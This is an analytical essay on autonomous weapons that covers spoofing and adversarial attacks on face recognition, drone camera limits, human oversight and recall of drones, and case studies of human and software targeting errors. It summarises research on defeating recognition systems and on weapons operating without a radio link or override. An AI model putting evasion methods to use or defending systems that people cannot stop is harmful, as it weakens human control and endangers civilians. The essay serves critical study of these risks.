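In November 2017 a Vietnamese security company, Bkav, claimed to have fooled Face ID, the face unlock on Apple's new iPhone X. Its first mask combined 3D printing, silicone and paper tape. Reuters' *Vietnamese researcher shows iPhone X face ID 'hack'* (2017) describes several demonstrations in which a company executive unlocked the phone first with his own face and then with the mask. The mask appeared to work each time, but he declined to register his face and repeat the test from scratch. Bkav (2017) then announced a second mask that cost about $200 and was made of stone powder, with printed infrared images of the eyes.

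The demonstrations did not include a fresh registration, so there is some doubt about how the phone had been set up. Even if the mask worked as Bkav claimed, its makers had to copy one known face and hold the mask in front of one phone. That is a serious problem for the phone's owner, but it is very different from making a drone mistake a stranger in the street for a wanted man.

### Attacks in 2025 and 2026

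Later attacks need less knowledge of the system they target. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) describes a printed patch made of blurred blobs. Its designers built it using only the similarity scores from one network, ArcFace. The patch deceived ArcFace in physical tests and also worked on a different network, FaceNet. But the designers did not test it on commercial systems, and they admitted that people nearby would probably notice it.

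*From Pixels to Reality* (2026) describes a pattern displayed on a phone screen that helps someone avoid recognition by a real camera. The method requires no knowledge of the camera's software. The paper notes that earlier researchers rarely tested commercial cameras. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) reviews other methods, including stickers, make-up, 3D-printed face coverings and projected light. These methods have become more reliable, but they often still require special equipment or a design made for one person.

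The highest recent success rate comes from an attack on Amazon Rekognition, a commercial online face-recognition service. *Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2026) reports successful impersonation in more than 92% of attempts, with only 100 queries per person, even at a threshold of 99, the recommended setting for law enforcement. But the figure comes from a standard collection of photographs, and the attack relies on the confidence scores that the service returns. A drone in flight returns no scores to the people below it. An enemy who recovered a working guidance computer from wreckage might be able to run such queries on it, though someone would still have to turn the result into something a person could wear outdoors.

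A less successful attack uses a "master face", an image designed to match many different people. *Casting the Net!* reports that in follow-up tests, such images worked only against outdated systems. Against recent systems under realistic conditions, they succeeded no more often than a random stranger's face would (the false match rate). The watchlist example may therefore describe a more common danger than any of these attacks, since it needs no attacker.

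### How well software detects a fake face

Many face-recognition systems run a second program that checks for a photograph, a mask or some other disguise. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 82 such programs from 45 developers (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*). The test used about 20,000 pictures and videos of nine types of attack, and 21,000 of genuine faces. The programs received only ordinary colour images and could not use depth sensors or prompt anyone to blink.

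NIST set each program's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of genuine faces, then counted the attacks it missed. The table gives the best program's result for four kinds of attack on still pictures. NIST kept some kinds of attack secret to discourage developers from tuning their programs to them.

| Attack | Missed when looking for impersonation | Missed when looking for evasion |
|---|---|---|
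| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 5% |
| Photograph or screen, with its edges visible | 0% | 0.9% |
| Photograph or screen, edges out of view | 0.5% | 6% |
| Undisclosed "type 4" | 13% | 62% |

Most programs did worse than these. Combining four of the more accurate programs gave better results than the best single program for every type of impersonation, and many programs did better with video than with a still image. A drone could combine programs and use video if its computer had enough processing power.

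The results are three years old, and NIST does not appear to have published a newer test of this kind. Its page on face evaluations, updated in April 2025, lists five tracks that accept repeat submissions, and spoof detection is not one of them (NIST, 2016). Academic results have continued to improve. *Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) reports an average error of 3.74% on image collections that the program had not trained on. That figure is the mean of the share of fakes accepted and the share of genuine faces rejected. But in the slide set *Challenges in Biometrics*, Schuckers (2026), the director of a US research centre on identification, calls spoof detection "still not a solved problem".

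Spoof detection would make a drone safer only if the drone broke off its attack when it detected a possible fake. A drone that instead treated a disguise as a sign of guilt would endanger anyone with a covered face. NIST counted surgical and fabric masks among its evasion attacks, and the best programs detected all of them at the 1% setting. Those programs would presumably also flag a nurse or a person with a cold who was wearing a mask.

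Spoof detection does not prevent accidental false matches. A bystander who resembles a wanted man has a genuine face, so even a perfect spoof detector would accept it.

### From a phone to a drone

Everyone in NIST's pictures cooperated, faced a fixed camera with a neutral expression, and appeared near the centre of the image. A drone searching a street would have none of these advantages.

Distance is the most obvious problem. The drone camera described earlier has a 60-degree field of view and produces images 1,920 pixels wide. A face 15 centimetres across covers about 125 of those pixels from 2 metres away, 25 from 10 metres, and 2 or 3 from 100 metres. The networks that Sharif and colleagues tested took input images 224 pixels wide. Enlarging a face from 3 pixels to 224 adds no detail, so a network could hardly tell people apart in this camera's images from 100 metres.

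A zoom lens helps but increases motion blur. With a 5-degree field of view, the same face covers about 33 pixels from 100 metres. But if the drone turns at 20 degrees per second and each exposure lasts 1/500 of a second, the picture smears across about 15 pixels, nearly half the width of the face. With the wide lens, the smear would be about one pixel. A stabilised mount can remove much of this movement, but it adds weight and cost to an expendable weapon.

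From high up, the drone's camera also captures more hair and hat than face. To look down at an angle of no more than 15 degrees from a height of 100 metres, the drone would have to stay about 390 metres from the person. At that distance, a face is about 9 pixels wide even with the zoom lens. Flying lower avoids this problem but makes the drone easier to hear and shoot down.

These calculations suggest that a drone high above a street would usually fail to recognize the person it was looking for, but they don't rule out false matches. Poor pictures lose the details that distinguish one face from another, so the false match rate measured on clear photographs would not reliably predict the rate in the air.

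Direct measurements would be better evidence than geometry. In the comparisons described earlier, even detectors that only had to find an object did much worse on aerial images, and recognising an individual takes more detail. Schuckers lists a new spoof-detection collection of real and fake faces, recorded at distances from 1 to 100 metres in 283 indoor and outdoor sessions, but reports no error rates for it.

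Distance also makes impersonation harder than it was in the laboratory. From 100 metres, a pair of printed glasses would fill only two or three pixels through the wide lens, too few to show their pattern. A scarf would still hide the face, so evading recognition from the air is easy and needs no special design.

Most of the objections about distance and angle would not apply to a small quadcopter hovering at eye level 2 metres from someone, perhaps inside a building, because its view would be almost as good as a phone's. A fixed-wing drone could also take a close picture during its dive, but at 20 metres per second its software would have only half a second after coming within 10 metres to recognise a mistake and steer away.

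Even the quadcopter would lack the second check that makes face-recognition errors tolerable elsewhere. A phone that fails to recognise its owner can ask for a passcode, and a border officer can compare the traveller with the passport. Taking a second picture would rarely reveal that the target is a lookalike, just as it would rarely reveal that a supposed personnel carrier is a van. A useful second check needs different evidence, such as a person's judgment or independent information about where the wanted man is.

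### Errors that fall on some groups more than others

False matches may be more common for some groups of people than for others. *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons*, a page campaigning against such weapons, argues that face recognition makes more errors with women and people of colour, and that weapons using it could help someone target an ethnic group. It gives no figures for the first claim, but NIST's 2019 report on demographic effects in face matching supports much of it. NIST found that false match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, depending on the algorithm, while rates of missed matches differed much less.

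Suppose there were such a gap in the watchlist example, and half of the 10,000 passers-by belonged to a group with a false match rate of one in 10,000, while the rate for the others remained one in 100,000. The average number of wrong matches would rise from 10 to 55, and 50 of them would involve people in the first group. An army that had chosen its threshold using photographs of its own soldiers might discover the higher error rate only after sending the drones abroad.

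The pattern does not extend to every kind of face software. In a 2023 test of spoof detection, Ngan and colleagues set each program to flag 3% of genuine pictures of white men, then compared the rates for other groups. The rates varied from program to program, with no obvious trend against any group. These rates measure how often a program mistakes genuine faces for fakes, so they neither support nor contradict the campaign's claim about identification.

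The campaign's second argument applies even if face-recognition software works well. Someone could use the software to attack an ethnic group, and that attack would be deliberate, like the attack on the bus described earlier.

### What armed drones are known to do with faces

There appears to be no confirmed case of an armed drone selecting and killing someone by recognising their face. The evidence people cite for such weapons is often about something else.

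*The Risks of Autonomous Weapons* reports that companies have cited their interest in developing lethal systems as a reason not to pledge against weaponising face recognition. The page does not name the companies, and their interest in building such weapons is weak evidence that the weapons would work.

In 2022 Ukrainian officials said they were using Clearview AI, a commercial face-search service, to identify dead Russian soldiers. A wrong match could greatly distress a family, but someone can check it against documents or other evidence, and the software doesn't fire weapons.

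The best-reported autonomous strike did not involve a face. *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the Russian drone over Zaporizhzhia described earlier was heading for propane tanks at a petrol station when it hit a wall. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* adds that Russian operators had chosen the general area but apparently not the tanks.

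The drone in a 2026 Swedish demonstration also identified targets by object type. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* describes a loitering munition that searched for about 200 seconds, ranked the targets it found, and attacked an armoured engineering vehicle, with a pilot standing by to take over.

Drones of this kind typically learn broad categories, such as "person" and "military truck", two examples given by International Business Times. The "person" category endangers civilians more than face recognition does. In the watchlist example, the software wrongly matched about one in 1,000 of the 10,000 passers-by, but a drone set to attack any "person" would treat all of them as targets without making a recognition error.

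## Why a drone keeps carrying out an order that no longer fits

A drone can identify every object correctly and still attack when its commander would want it to stop, because the situation can change after launch. A ceasefire may begin, friendly troops may capture the vehicles it is looking for, or villagers may come home. A soldier with the same order might notice the change and hesitate, but the drone's software only compares its sensor readings with conditions that people wrote beforehand.

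### From an order to a mission file

Suppose a commander orders her drone unit to destroy the armoured vehicles in a valley that afternoon, and adds that the villagers have left. An operator turns the order into a mission file, a set of values that the drone loads before take-off.

| What the commander said | What the mission file contains |
|---|---|
| In the valley | Coordinates for the corners of the search area |
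| This afternoon | A start time of 14:00 and an end time of 16:00 |
| Armoured vehicles | One target class, "armoured vehicle", with a minimum score of 0.75 |
| Destroy them | An attack rule: dive if the class, score, position and time all meet the conditions |
| The villagers have left | Nothing |

The commander approved the attack because the valley was empty, but the file stores no value for this that the software could check. The drone would therefore treat an armoured vehicle with 30 people around it the same way as one on an empty road.

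Developers could add a condition that forbids a dive if the detector finds a person within 50 metres of the target. That would help when the detector found the people, but it would cover only one of the assumptions behind the order. The order also depended on the fighting still going on at 15:00 and the vehicles still belonging to the enemy.

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) calls this weakness brittleness. An autonomous system does exactly what people programmed it to do, which makes it reliable in the conditions they expected and unreliable in others. Scharre argues that a person can use common sense, and might dismiss target coordinates that turned out to be their own base. But people don't always catch such errors. In Afghanistan in 2001, an air controller read out his own unit's position and a bomber crew attacked it.

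The contrast is also smaller than in 2016. A newer model that combines vision and language could detect a crowd around a vehicle even if nobody had listed crowds as a condition. But someone would still have to write a rule that used that detection, and the model would have to run on a small drone's computer.

Some experts think future weapons should be required to have AI, because ordinary shells and unguided bombs fall without any check on what they will hit, according to the New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026). An artillery shell can't respond to villagers who arrive after the gun has fired, so a drone that checks for people would be an improvement. A drone without that check could be worse than a shell, because a shell typically lands within a minute or two, while a loitering munition may search for hours using the same old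 information.

### When civilians arrive after launch

The drone takes off at 14:00. At 14:12 two buses bring villagers back to the valley and stop beside an armoured vehicle that is blocking the road. At 14:20 the drone's detector gives the vehicle a score of 0.85, and all four conditions of the attack rule are met.

If a person must approve each strike, the drone sends a picture to its operator and circles while it waits for approval. The operator sees the buses and refuses. This works only if the picture is clear enough to show the buses and the operator looks at more than the box around the vehicle. An operator who has just approved 20 correct targets may approve this one too.

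With a person on the loop, the drone starts its dive and the operator has until impact to cancel it. A dive from 300 metres at 30 metres per second takes ten seconds. Suppose the picture takes one second to arrive, the operator needs four seconds to notice the buses and three to decide and press a button, and the command takes one second to reach the drone. The dive stops after nine seconds. If the operator is watching several drones and looks at this screen two seconds late, the command arrives one second after impact.

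Without a person monitoring the drone, nobody sees the picture and the drone hits the vehicle. If a villager telephoned a warning that reached the commander at 14:15, the commander would know five minutes before the attack that her order no longer fitted, but she would have no way to contact the drone and could only refuse to launch another.

A person can still change the outcome of an attack seconds before impact, as an incident from the Kosovo war shows. On 17 April 1999, according to an account that Scharre quotes, the crew of an American F-15E launched a remotely steered weapon at the reported position of a mobile radar in Serbia. Twelve seconds before impact, the infrared picture became clearer, and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The recording later showed a church and nothing that anyone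 could positively identify as a radar.

A weapon flying to fixed coordinates would probably have hit the church, but one that searched for radar signals might have found none and also spared it. The incident is strong evidence for keeping the ability to abort, but much weaker evidence against letting software search for targets.

People can also misunderstand what their own command will do. Scharre gives an example from the Patriot shootdown of the American F/A-18 in 2003. After the loss of the Tornado, the Army kept Patriot batteries on standby to prevent automatic firing. One battery then reported an incoming ballistic missile, which was later found to be a false track, probably caused by electromagnetic interference. The operator switched the battery to "ready" to prepare for an engagement. The battery was in automatic firing mode, so it fired immediately, and its missile hit the F/A-18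 for reasons that Army investigators could not establish. The operator had either not known about the mode or forgotten it.

### How much damage before someone steps in

Scharre uses "damage potential" to mean the harm a failing system could do before a person can correct it. It depends on the inherent hazard, which is how dangerous the task is in that setting, and on the time between failure and correction. For weapons, he also counts the speed of attacks, the ammunition on board and the area within reach. An autonomous weapon with 2,000-pound bombs is more hazardous than one with a taser, and a weapon that targets people endangers civilians more than one that targets only tanks.

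Scharre gives no formula, but a simple one captures the effect of time and ammunition:

wrong attacks = the smaller of *r* × *t* and *M*

Here *r* is the number of wrong attacks per minute, *t* is the number of minutes until someone stops the weapon, and *M* is the number of munitions it carries. Suppose a reusable drone carries eight small bombs, and a fault makes it attack a wrong target every two minutes.

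| Weapon and control | Wrong attacks per minute | Minutes until it stops | Munitions | Wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reusable drone, attentive operator on the loop | 0.5 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Reusable drone, distracted operator on the loop | 0.5 | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Reusable drone, no radio link | 0.5 | 60 | 8 | 8 |
| Loitering munition, no radio link | 0.5 | 60 | 1 | 1 |

Every two minutes of delay allows another wrong attack until the reusable drone runs out of bombs after 16 minutes. With a person in the loop, the same fault would cause a wrong attack only if the operator approved it, and the operator could refuse the next one after seeing the result.

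The delay includes the time people need to realise that something is wrong. Scharre's example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. Staff took eight minutes to discover that one valve was wrongly closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another was stuck open. A drone is much simpler than a nuclear reactor, but its operator may have little information except a small, shaky video.

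A single-use weapon can make only one wrong attack, but the longer it searches, the more likely that attack becomes. Scharre compares two weapons that home in on radar signals. HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a known or likely radar. The Harpy, a loitering munition, can search for more than two and a half hours. If each wrongly accepted a civilian radar once every five hours of searching, on average, the chance of at least one such error in *t* hours would be 1 − *e*^(−*t*/5), or 1.5% for HARM and 39% for the Harpy.

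The real difference could be larger, because HARM also searches a much smaller area, which makes an error even less likely. It could also be smaller, because a Harpy that quickly finds a genuine enemy radar stops searching.

### The runaway gun

Scharre's later book, *Army of None*, uses the term "runaway gun" for an out-of-control weapon that keeps attacking. Common Dreams' *Humanity's Final Arms Race* (2021) explains that a literal runaway gun is a defective machine gun that keeps firing after the gunner releases the trigger. The gunner can still break the ammunition belt or try to point the gun in a safe direction, but the article says an autonomous weapon by definition has no such safeguard. It adds that an autonomous weapon need not be defective to have the same effect. For example, a reusable version of the drone in the valley would keep attacking vehicles in the crowd until it ran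 out of bombs, even with a perfect detector.

The claim about safeguards goes too far. The US definition of an autonomous weapon includes weapons that an operator can override, so only a drone with nobody in or on the loop lacks that safeguard. Having a person beside the weapon doesn't guarantee safety either. When the anti-aircraft gun at Lohatla killed nine South African soldiers in 2007, the burst lasted two seconds or less by both published estimates, so even a gunner within arm's reach could hardly have reacted in time.

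The comparison with a runaway machine gun is weakest for the drones that armies use up in large numbers. A runaway gun may have hundreds of rounds left, but a loitering munition can strike only once, so repeated wrong strikes would require many munitions with the same fault. Scharre accepts that a malfunctioning Harpy could attack at most one wrong target. He writes that the operator could then stop launching more, but might be unable to recall those already in the air.

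For single-use drones, the rate of launches matters more than the rate at which one drone attacks. If an army launches one every three minutes and takes half an hour to learn that the first has hit a bus, it will have launched about ten more by then. The whole operation is comparable to a runaway gun, provided the drones share the fault and nobody can recall them.

*Army of None* also considers the hacking of an autonomous weapon, which could be worse than a runaway gun because an enemy could choose the targets.

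### Why armies give up the radio link

The most direct way to stop a wrong attack is to order the drone to abort, which usually requires a radio link. Jamming makes that link unreliable. If a drone must wait for approval and its operator can't see the drone's images or send a reply, the flight is wasted. Software that selects the target lets the mission continue without that approval.

Once a drone can operate without a radio link, an army has other reasons to remove the antenna. A drone that transmits nothing is harder to detect, and one that needs no pilot puts fewer people at risk. Kramer reports that drone pilots have become prime targets in Ukraine.

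Removing a drone's antenna limits recall more than jamming does. A jammed drone with a working receiver might still pick up an order to return after it leaves the jammed area, but a drone with no receiver can't pick one up anywhere, even if its commander learns of the mistake an hour before the attack.

Removing the link could also keep out hackers, because an enemy can't radio false commands to a drone that has no receiver. Scharre calls this "a strange choice", because malicious software could still get in during maintenance, and the army would have lost its chance to regain control. His objection is convincing for a large drone with many weapons, but weaker for a cheap drone that can attack only once, because a recall would prevent less damage.

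A person can stay involved despite jamming. Scharre suggested jam-resistant, short-range links to people in nearby vehicles, who would receive a picture of the target and approve or reject the target. Some drones in Ukraine trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming doesn't affect, but the cable's length limits their range.

In 2016 Scharre thought it unclear whether armies would need fully autonomous weapons for attack. The war in Ukraine has since strengthened the military case for them. A guidance computer costs a few hundred dollars, and fitting thousands of expendable drones with links that survive heavy jamming would probably cost much more.

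Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, told Scharre that if a swarm of robots behaved unexpectedly, its operators "would just shut it down". *Army of None* notes that the swarm might be out of communication, or that the fault itself might prevent it from accepting the command. A software shutdown switch can also have bugs. The Russian drones that investigators examined in Zaporizhzhia had no antennas, so no operator could have shut them down by radio.

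### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone that looked like a model aeroplane hit a wall near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and exploded. Shrapnel killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Later accounts of the drone's software rely mainly on Kramer's report, so their agreement adds little independent confirmation.

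According to Kramer's sources (Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the team that examined the wreckage), Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. Once it was close, the software chose the exact target, most likely propane tanks, which its developers had trained it to recognise. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute described the drone as a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects.

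The drone never reached the tanks. The Insider, a Russian investigative news site, says it failed to get round a building near the station. Главком's *Російський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом убив трьох цивільних у Запоріжжі* says it caught a wall while manoeuvring beside a residential building. According to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026), Bubynets died in hospital. None of these accounts explains why the drone hit the wall. The software may have failed to detect the wall, or the drone may have turned too late or too widely.

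Investigators of this attack and others in the city found drones with cameras but no antennas, and with Jetson Orin computers made by the American company Nvidia. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) also reports that the computer was unencrypted and its object-recognition code was still readable. Ukrainian officials say the computer held the terrain images and targeting code described earlier. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) adds that the drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting.

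Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that missing antennas alone wouldn't prove that software chose the target, because the drone could have been following a preprogrammed route. The code is much stronger evidence, but the public has only a description of it from officials in Ukraine, which is at war with Russia. Reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones, which had not exploded, but Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians does not appear in the New York Times article. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computer was a Jetson Orin, but that doesn't establish what software it was running.

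Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Washington think tank CSIS, called this the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. In Rzeczpospolita's report, her view depends on the findings being confirmed. Russia was probably testing drones in Zaporizhzhia that select their own targets, but it is less certain what this drone's software did in its last seconds.

If the Ukrainian account is right, people trained the drone to attack propane tanks and sent it to the petrol station, so the choice of target was not a malfunction. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that during its tests Russia had been aiming at pumps and tanks at petrol stations and at military recruitment centres, though it was unclear why. A petrol station can become a military objective if an army gets its fuel there, but none of these accounts says that this one had. On the evidence so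 far, this looks like a deliberate attack on a civilian object, which the law treats separately from an indiscriminate attack.

A malfunction kept the drone from reaching the propane tanks, but its warhead still exploded and killed people. Nothing in the reports suggests that the software mistook the victims for a target, so the strike is poor evidence about false positives. If the drone had worked properly, the exploding tanks could have killed more people.

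The strike is better evidence about missing variables and the inability to recall a drone. None of the accounts mentions a check for people near the tanks. If the operators had learned that the station was crowded, they could not have called the drone back by radio.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Another frequently cited case is the use of the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition, in Libya's civil war. Corvinák, a Hungarian website, claims, without naming a source, that a Kargu-2 malfunctioned in March 2020, identified targets in a populated area and caused civilian casualties.

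The best-known evidence about the Kargu-2 in Libya is a report by the UN panel of experts monitoring the country's arms embargo (United Nations, 2021). It describes an offensive against Khalifa Haftar's forces that the government in Tripoli announced on 27 March 2020. According to the panel, drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down supply convoys and retreating fighters. The panel said the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, which it called a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

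The panel describes these attacks without mentioning a malfunction, an attack on a populated area or civilian deaths from a Kargu-2. The panel says what the weapons could do but documents no particular strike, so it doesn't establish that a Kargu-2 killed anyone after selecting a target by itself. Elsewhere the report records 17 civilian deaths at Qasr Bin Ghashir on 3 June 2020, but the panel's images were not sharp enough to identify the explosives.

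Corvinák also confuses the two sides, claiming that the Libyan National Army used the drone against Haftar's soldiers, when that army was Haftar's own. The panel lists the Kargu-2 among Turkey's transfers to the opposing side and says it identified the transfer on 27 May 2020. The weapons could have arrived earlier, so the date doesn't disprove the story. But without a source for either the fault or the casualties, Corvinák's account is not credible evidence of a malfunction.

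### Ukraine's own tests

Ukraine has also tested fully autonomous target selection. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, told The New York Times about tests of an entirely autonomous system in late July 2026, according to Kramer. Meduza says Ukraine's tests took place in Russian-annexed Crimea and that there have been no reports of deaths from them.

*The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare* (Scharre, 2024) reports that the Ukrainian company Saker claimed earlier, in 2023, that its Saker Scout drone had carried out small-scale autonomous attacks. Nobody had independently verified this.

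Officials and a manufacturer made these claims, and they gave no count of how often the drones selected the wrong target. The absence of reported deaths is only weak evidence of safety, because outsiders have little access to Crimea and an attack on the wrong vehicle there might never be reported publicly. In September the defence ministry said that a human still decides whether to strike. This doesn't contradict Fedorov, because the ministry was describing guidance modules that follow a target the operator has already chosen.

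## How people hit the wrong targets

Human mistakes in war are better documented than those of autonomous weapons. This section draws on official investigations of American attacks on an airliner in 1988, a hospital in 2015 and a family's car in 2021. The investigators had recordings and could question the people involved, but each time the US military was investigating itself. Before each weapon hit, someone on the American side had information that pointed to a civilian target.

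### An airliner mistaken for a fighter

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, fired two missiles at what its crew believed was an Iranian F-14 fighter coming to attack. The aircraft was Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai, and all 290 people aboard died.

The crew of the Vincennes had reasons to expect an attack. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield, and intelligence reports had warned of an assault around the Fourth of July. The ship was already fighting Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, 27 minutes late, and headed towards it. The Airbus did not answer the crew's radio warnings.

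An operator's equipment then briefly picked up a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, which seemed to confirm the threat. The operator had set the equipment to listen around Bandar Abbas, and it did not follow the Airbus automatically, so the code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. One officer suggested that they might be tracking a commercial aircraft, but nobody else disputed the F-14 label.

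Tapes from the ship's radar system, Aegis, show that it correctly tracked the Airbus climbing steadily inside a civilian air corridor. But the sailor responsible for the air picture announced several times that the aircraft was descending, although his own display showed it climbing. The captain's air-defence adviser did not check the display in front of him before repeating this to the captain. The adviser later said he had no reason to doubt people he knew to be reliable.

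Either man could have corrected the report, but they had little time. The decision to fire came seven minutes after the first radar contact and only 20 to 30 seconds after the first false report of a descent. The captain was concentrating on the gunboats, and the large screens in front of him could not show altitude in real time.

General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the false report may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have settled the issue, because the aircraft was still approaching and still silent. Crowe's argument has some force, because even a correct report could still have left the captain thinking that he probably faced a fighter. If he was 90% sure of that beforehand (odds of 9 to 1), and an airliner was four times as likely as an attacking fighter to be climbing at that point, a correct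 report would have cut the odds to 9 to 4, leaving him 69% sure. But he had already held his fire at 20 miles because he lacked electronic evidence of a fighter, so he was still weighing new information, and Crist may well have been right.

American officials recognised within hours that the ship had hit an airliner. John Buche, a former US diplomat, told ADST (2014), an oral-history archive, that he saw Crowe explaining the mistake on television that morning. Crowe's first account, much like the crew's, described a diving aircraft outside its usual corridor, and these details took longer to correct. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared his account with the investigation's findings.

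The Pentagon disciplined nobody. But it promised to change the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

### The hospital in Kunduz

Early on 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, northern Afghanistan, killing at least 42 people. The crew mistook the hospital for an Afghan intelligence building a few hundred metres away that the Taliban had seized.

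General John Campbell, the American commander in Afghanistan, presented the main findings of the military investigation that November, and Central Command released a redacted report in April 2016. The investigators described this sequence:

1. The crew took off early to support troops in combat, without a full briefing or the list of sites that they must not strike.
2. The aircraft's data link failed, so the crew could not send video or receive electronic messages.
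3. They moved further from the city after a missile threatened the aircraft. From there, the coordinates of the intelligence building directed their sensors to an open field.
4. They looked for a nearby building that matched a verbal description of the target, and chose the hospital.
5. When the aircraft returned to its original orbit, the coordinates led to the correct building. The crew relied on the description instead.

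Headquarters had a chance to stop the attack. About a minute before firing, the crew sent headquarters the coordinates of the building they were about to hit. Staff there had access to the no-strike list, which included the hospital, but did not notice the match. MSF had sent the military the hospital's coordinates again only days before.

The gunship opened fire at 2:08 a.m. MSF staff reached an American officer by phone at about 2:20, but headquarters and the special operations commander did not realize the mistake until 2:37. By then the gunship had fired 211 shells over 29 minutes and stopped. If it fired at a steady rate, about 120 of those shells came after the call.

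Central Command disciplined 16 people. Its investigators found that some had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war, but Central Command did not consider the attack a war crime because nobody had intended to hit a hospital.

### The white Toyota in Kabul

The third attack took place on 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber at Kabul airport had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans. Intelligence suggested the next attackers might use a white Toyota Corolla, a very common car in Kabul. American drone crews followed one for about eight hours and came to believe its driver was moving explosives.

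The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation and had been loading containers of water. The missile killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and reported his findings in November 2021. He blamed errors in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. He found no violation of the law. The drone video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, though Said thought someone watching in real time could easily have missed the child. CNN reported that the CIA had warned of civilians, possibly including children, but only seconds before impact.

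Some analysts suspected civilian deaths within minutes of the strike and judged within three hours that the missile had killed children, according to records that The New York Times obtained through a lawsuit and reported in January 2023. But General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, publicly called it a "righteous strike" on 1 September. The Pentagon admitted the mistake on 17 September, a week after the newspaper published evidence that Ahmadi was an aid worker.

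### Why nobody corrected the mistakes in time

Time pressure explains part of the Vincennes shootdown but little of the Kabul strike, where the crews had eight hours. More time helps only if people use it to look for evidence against their theory. Otherwise it can make things worse, because someone who already suspects a driver will see more ordinary stops and errands that seem to confirm the suspicion.

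Expectation played a part in all three attacks. A psychiatrist and a physiologist who examined the Vincennes case for the U.S. Department of Defense suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation for the false altitude reports. On this account, a sailor who was certain that he saw an attacking F-14 unconsciously rejected numbers that contradicted it. Investigators could not establish this directly, and three other crew members also believed that the aircraft was descending. They may have believed it because they heard him say so, in which case their agreement was not independent evidence.

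Missing information played a larger part at Kunduz. The crew did not have the no-strike list, headquarters did not have the crew's video, and only headquarters could have compared the coordinates with the list. On the Vincennes, the captain had moved his best air-defence officer to a seat beside him, leaving a less experienced officer in the position that should have provided a second check on the reports.

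The evidence on fatigue is weaker. Campbell listed it as a factor at Kunduz, where American special forces had been fighting for almost five days, and the medical team listed both stress and fatigue as factors for the Vincennes. But neither investigation could measure how much fatigue changed anyone's decision.

Kunduz also shows that people do not always stop after making a mistake. A person was aiming the gun throughout, and the crew kept firing for almost half an hour. As in the previous section's formula, the damage grew with the rate of fire and the time before the gun stopped. MSF was at least able to telephone someone who could contact the crew.

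### How common misidentification is

Investigators choose to study serious cases, so these three can't show how often misidentification kills civilians. CNA, an American research organisation, has analysed military records of civilian casualties. According to the most quoted figure from its studies, misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan. Most of the rest were people near a correctly identified target.

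Azmat Khan's 2021 investigation for The New York Times gave a lower figure. It used more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of civilian-casualty reports, mainly from the air war in Iraq and Syria. The military recorded misidentification in only 4% of cases. At the sites the newspaper visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17% of incidents but nearly a third of deaths and injuries.

The three percentages don't measure the same thing. The CNA figure covers a war with many ground patrols and checkpoints, where soldiers shot at people who drove or walked towards them. The newspaper's figures cover air strikes, and its reporters could visit only some of the sites. If mistaken attacks kill more people on average than other attacks, they also make up a smaller share of incidents than of victims. Military records are likely to miss cases, because an army that wrongly believes it killed fighters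 has no reason to open an inquiry.

These percentages don't measure how often people misidentify targets. Misidentification could cause half of all civilian casualties whether it happens in one attack in ten or one in a thousand. Calculating the error rate would require the number of attacks in which people identified the target correctly, which armies seldom publish.

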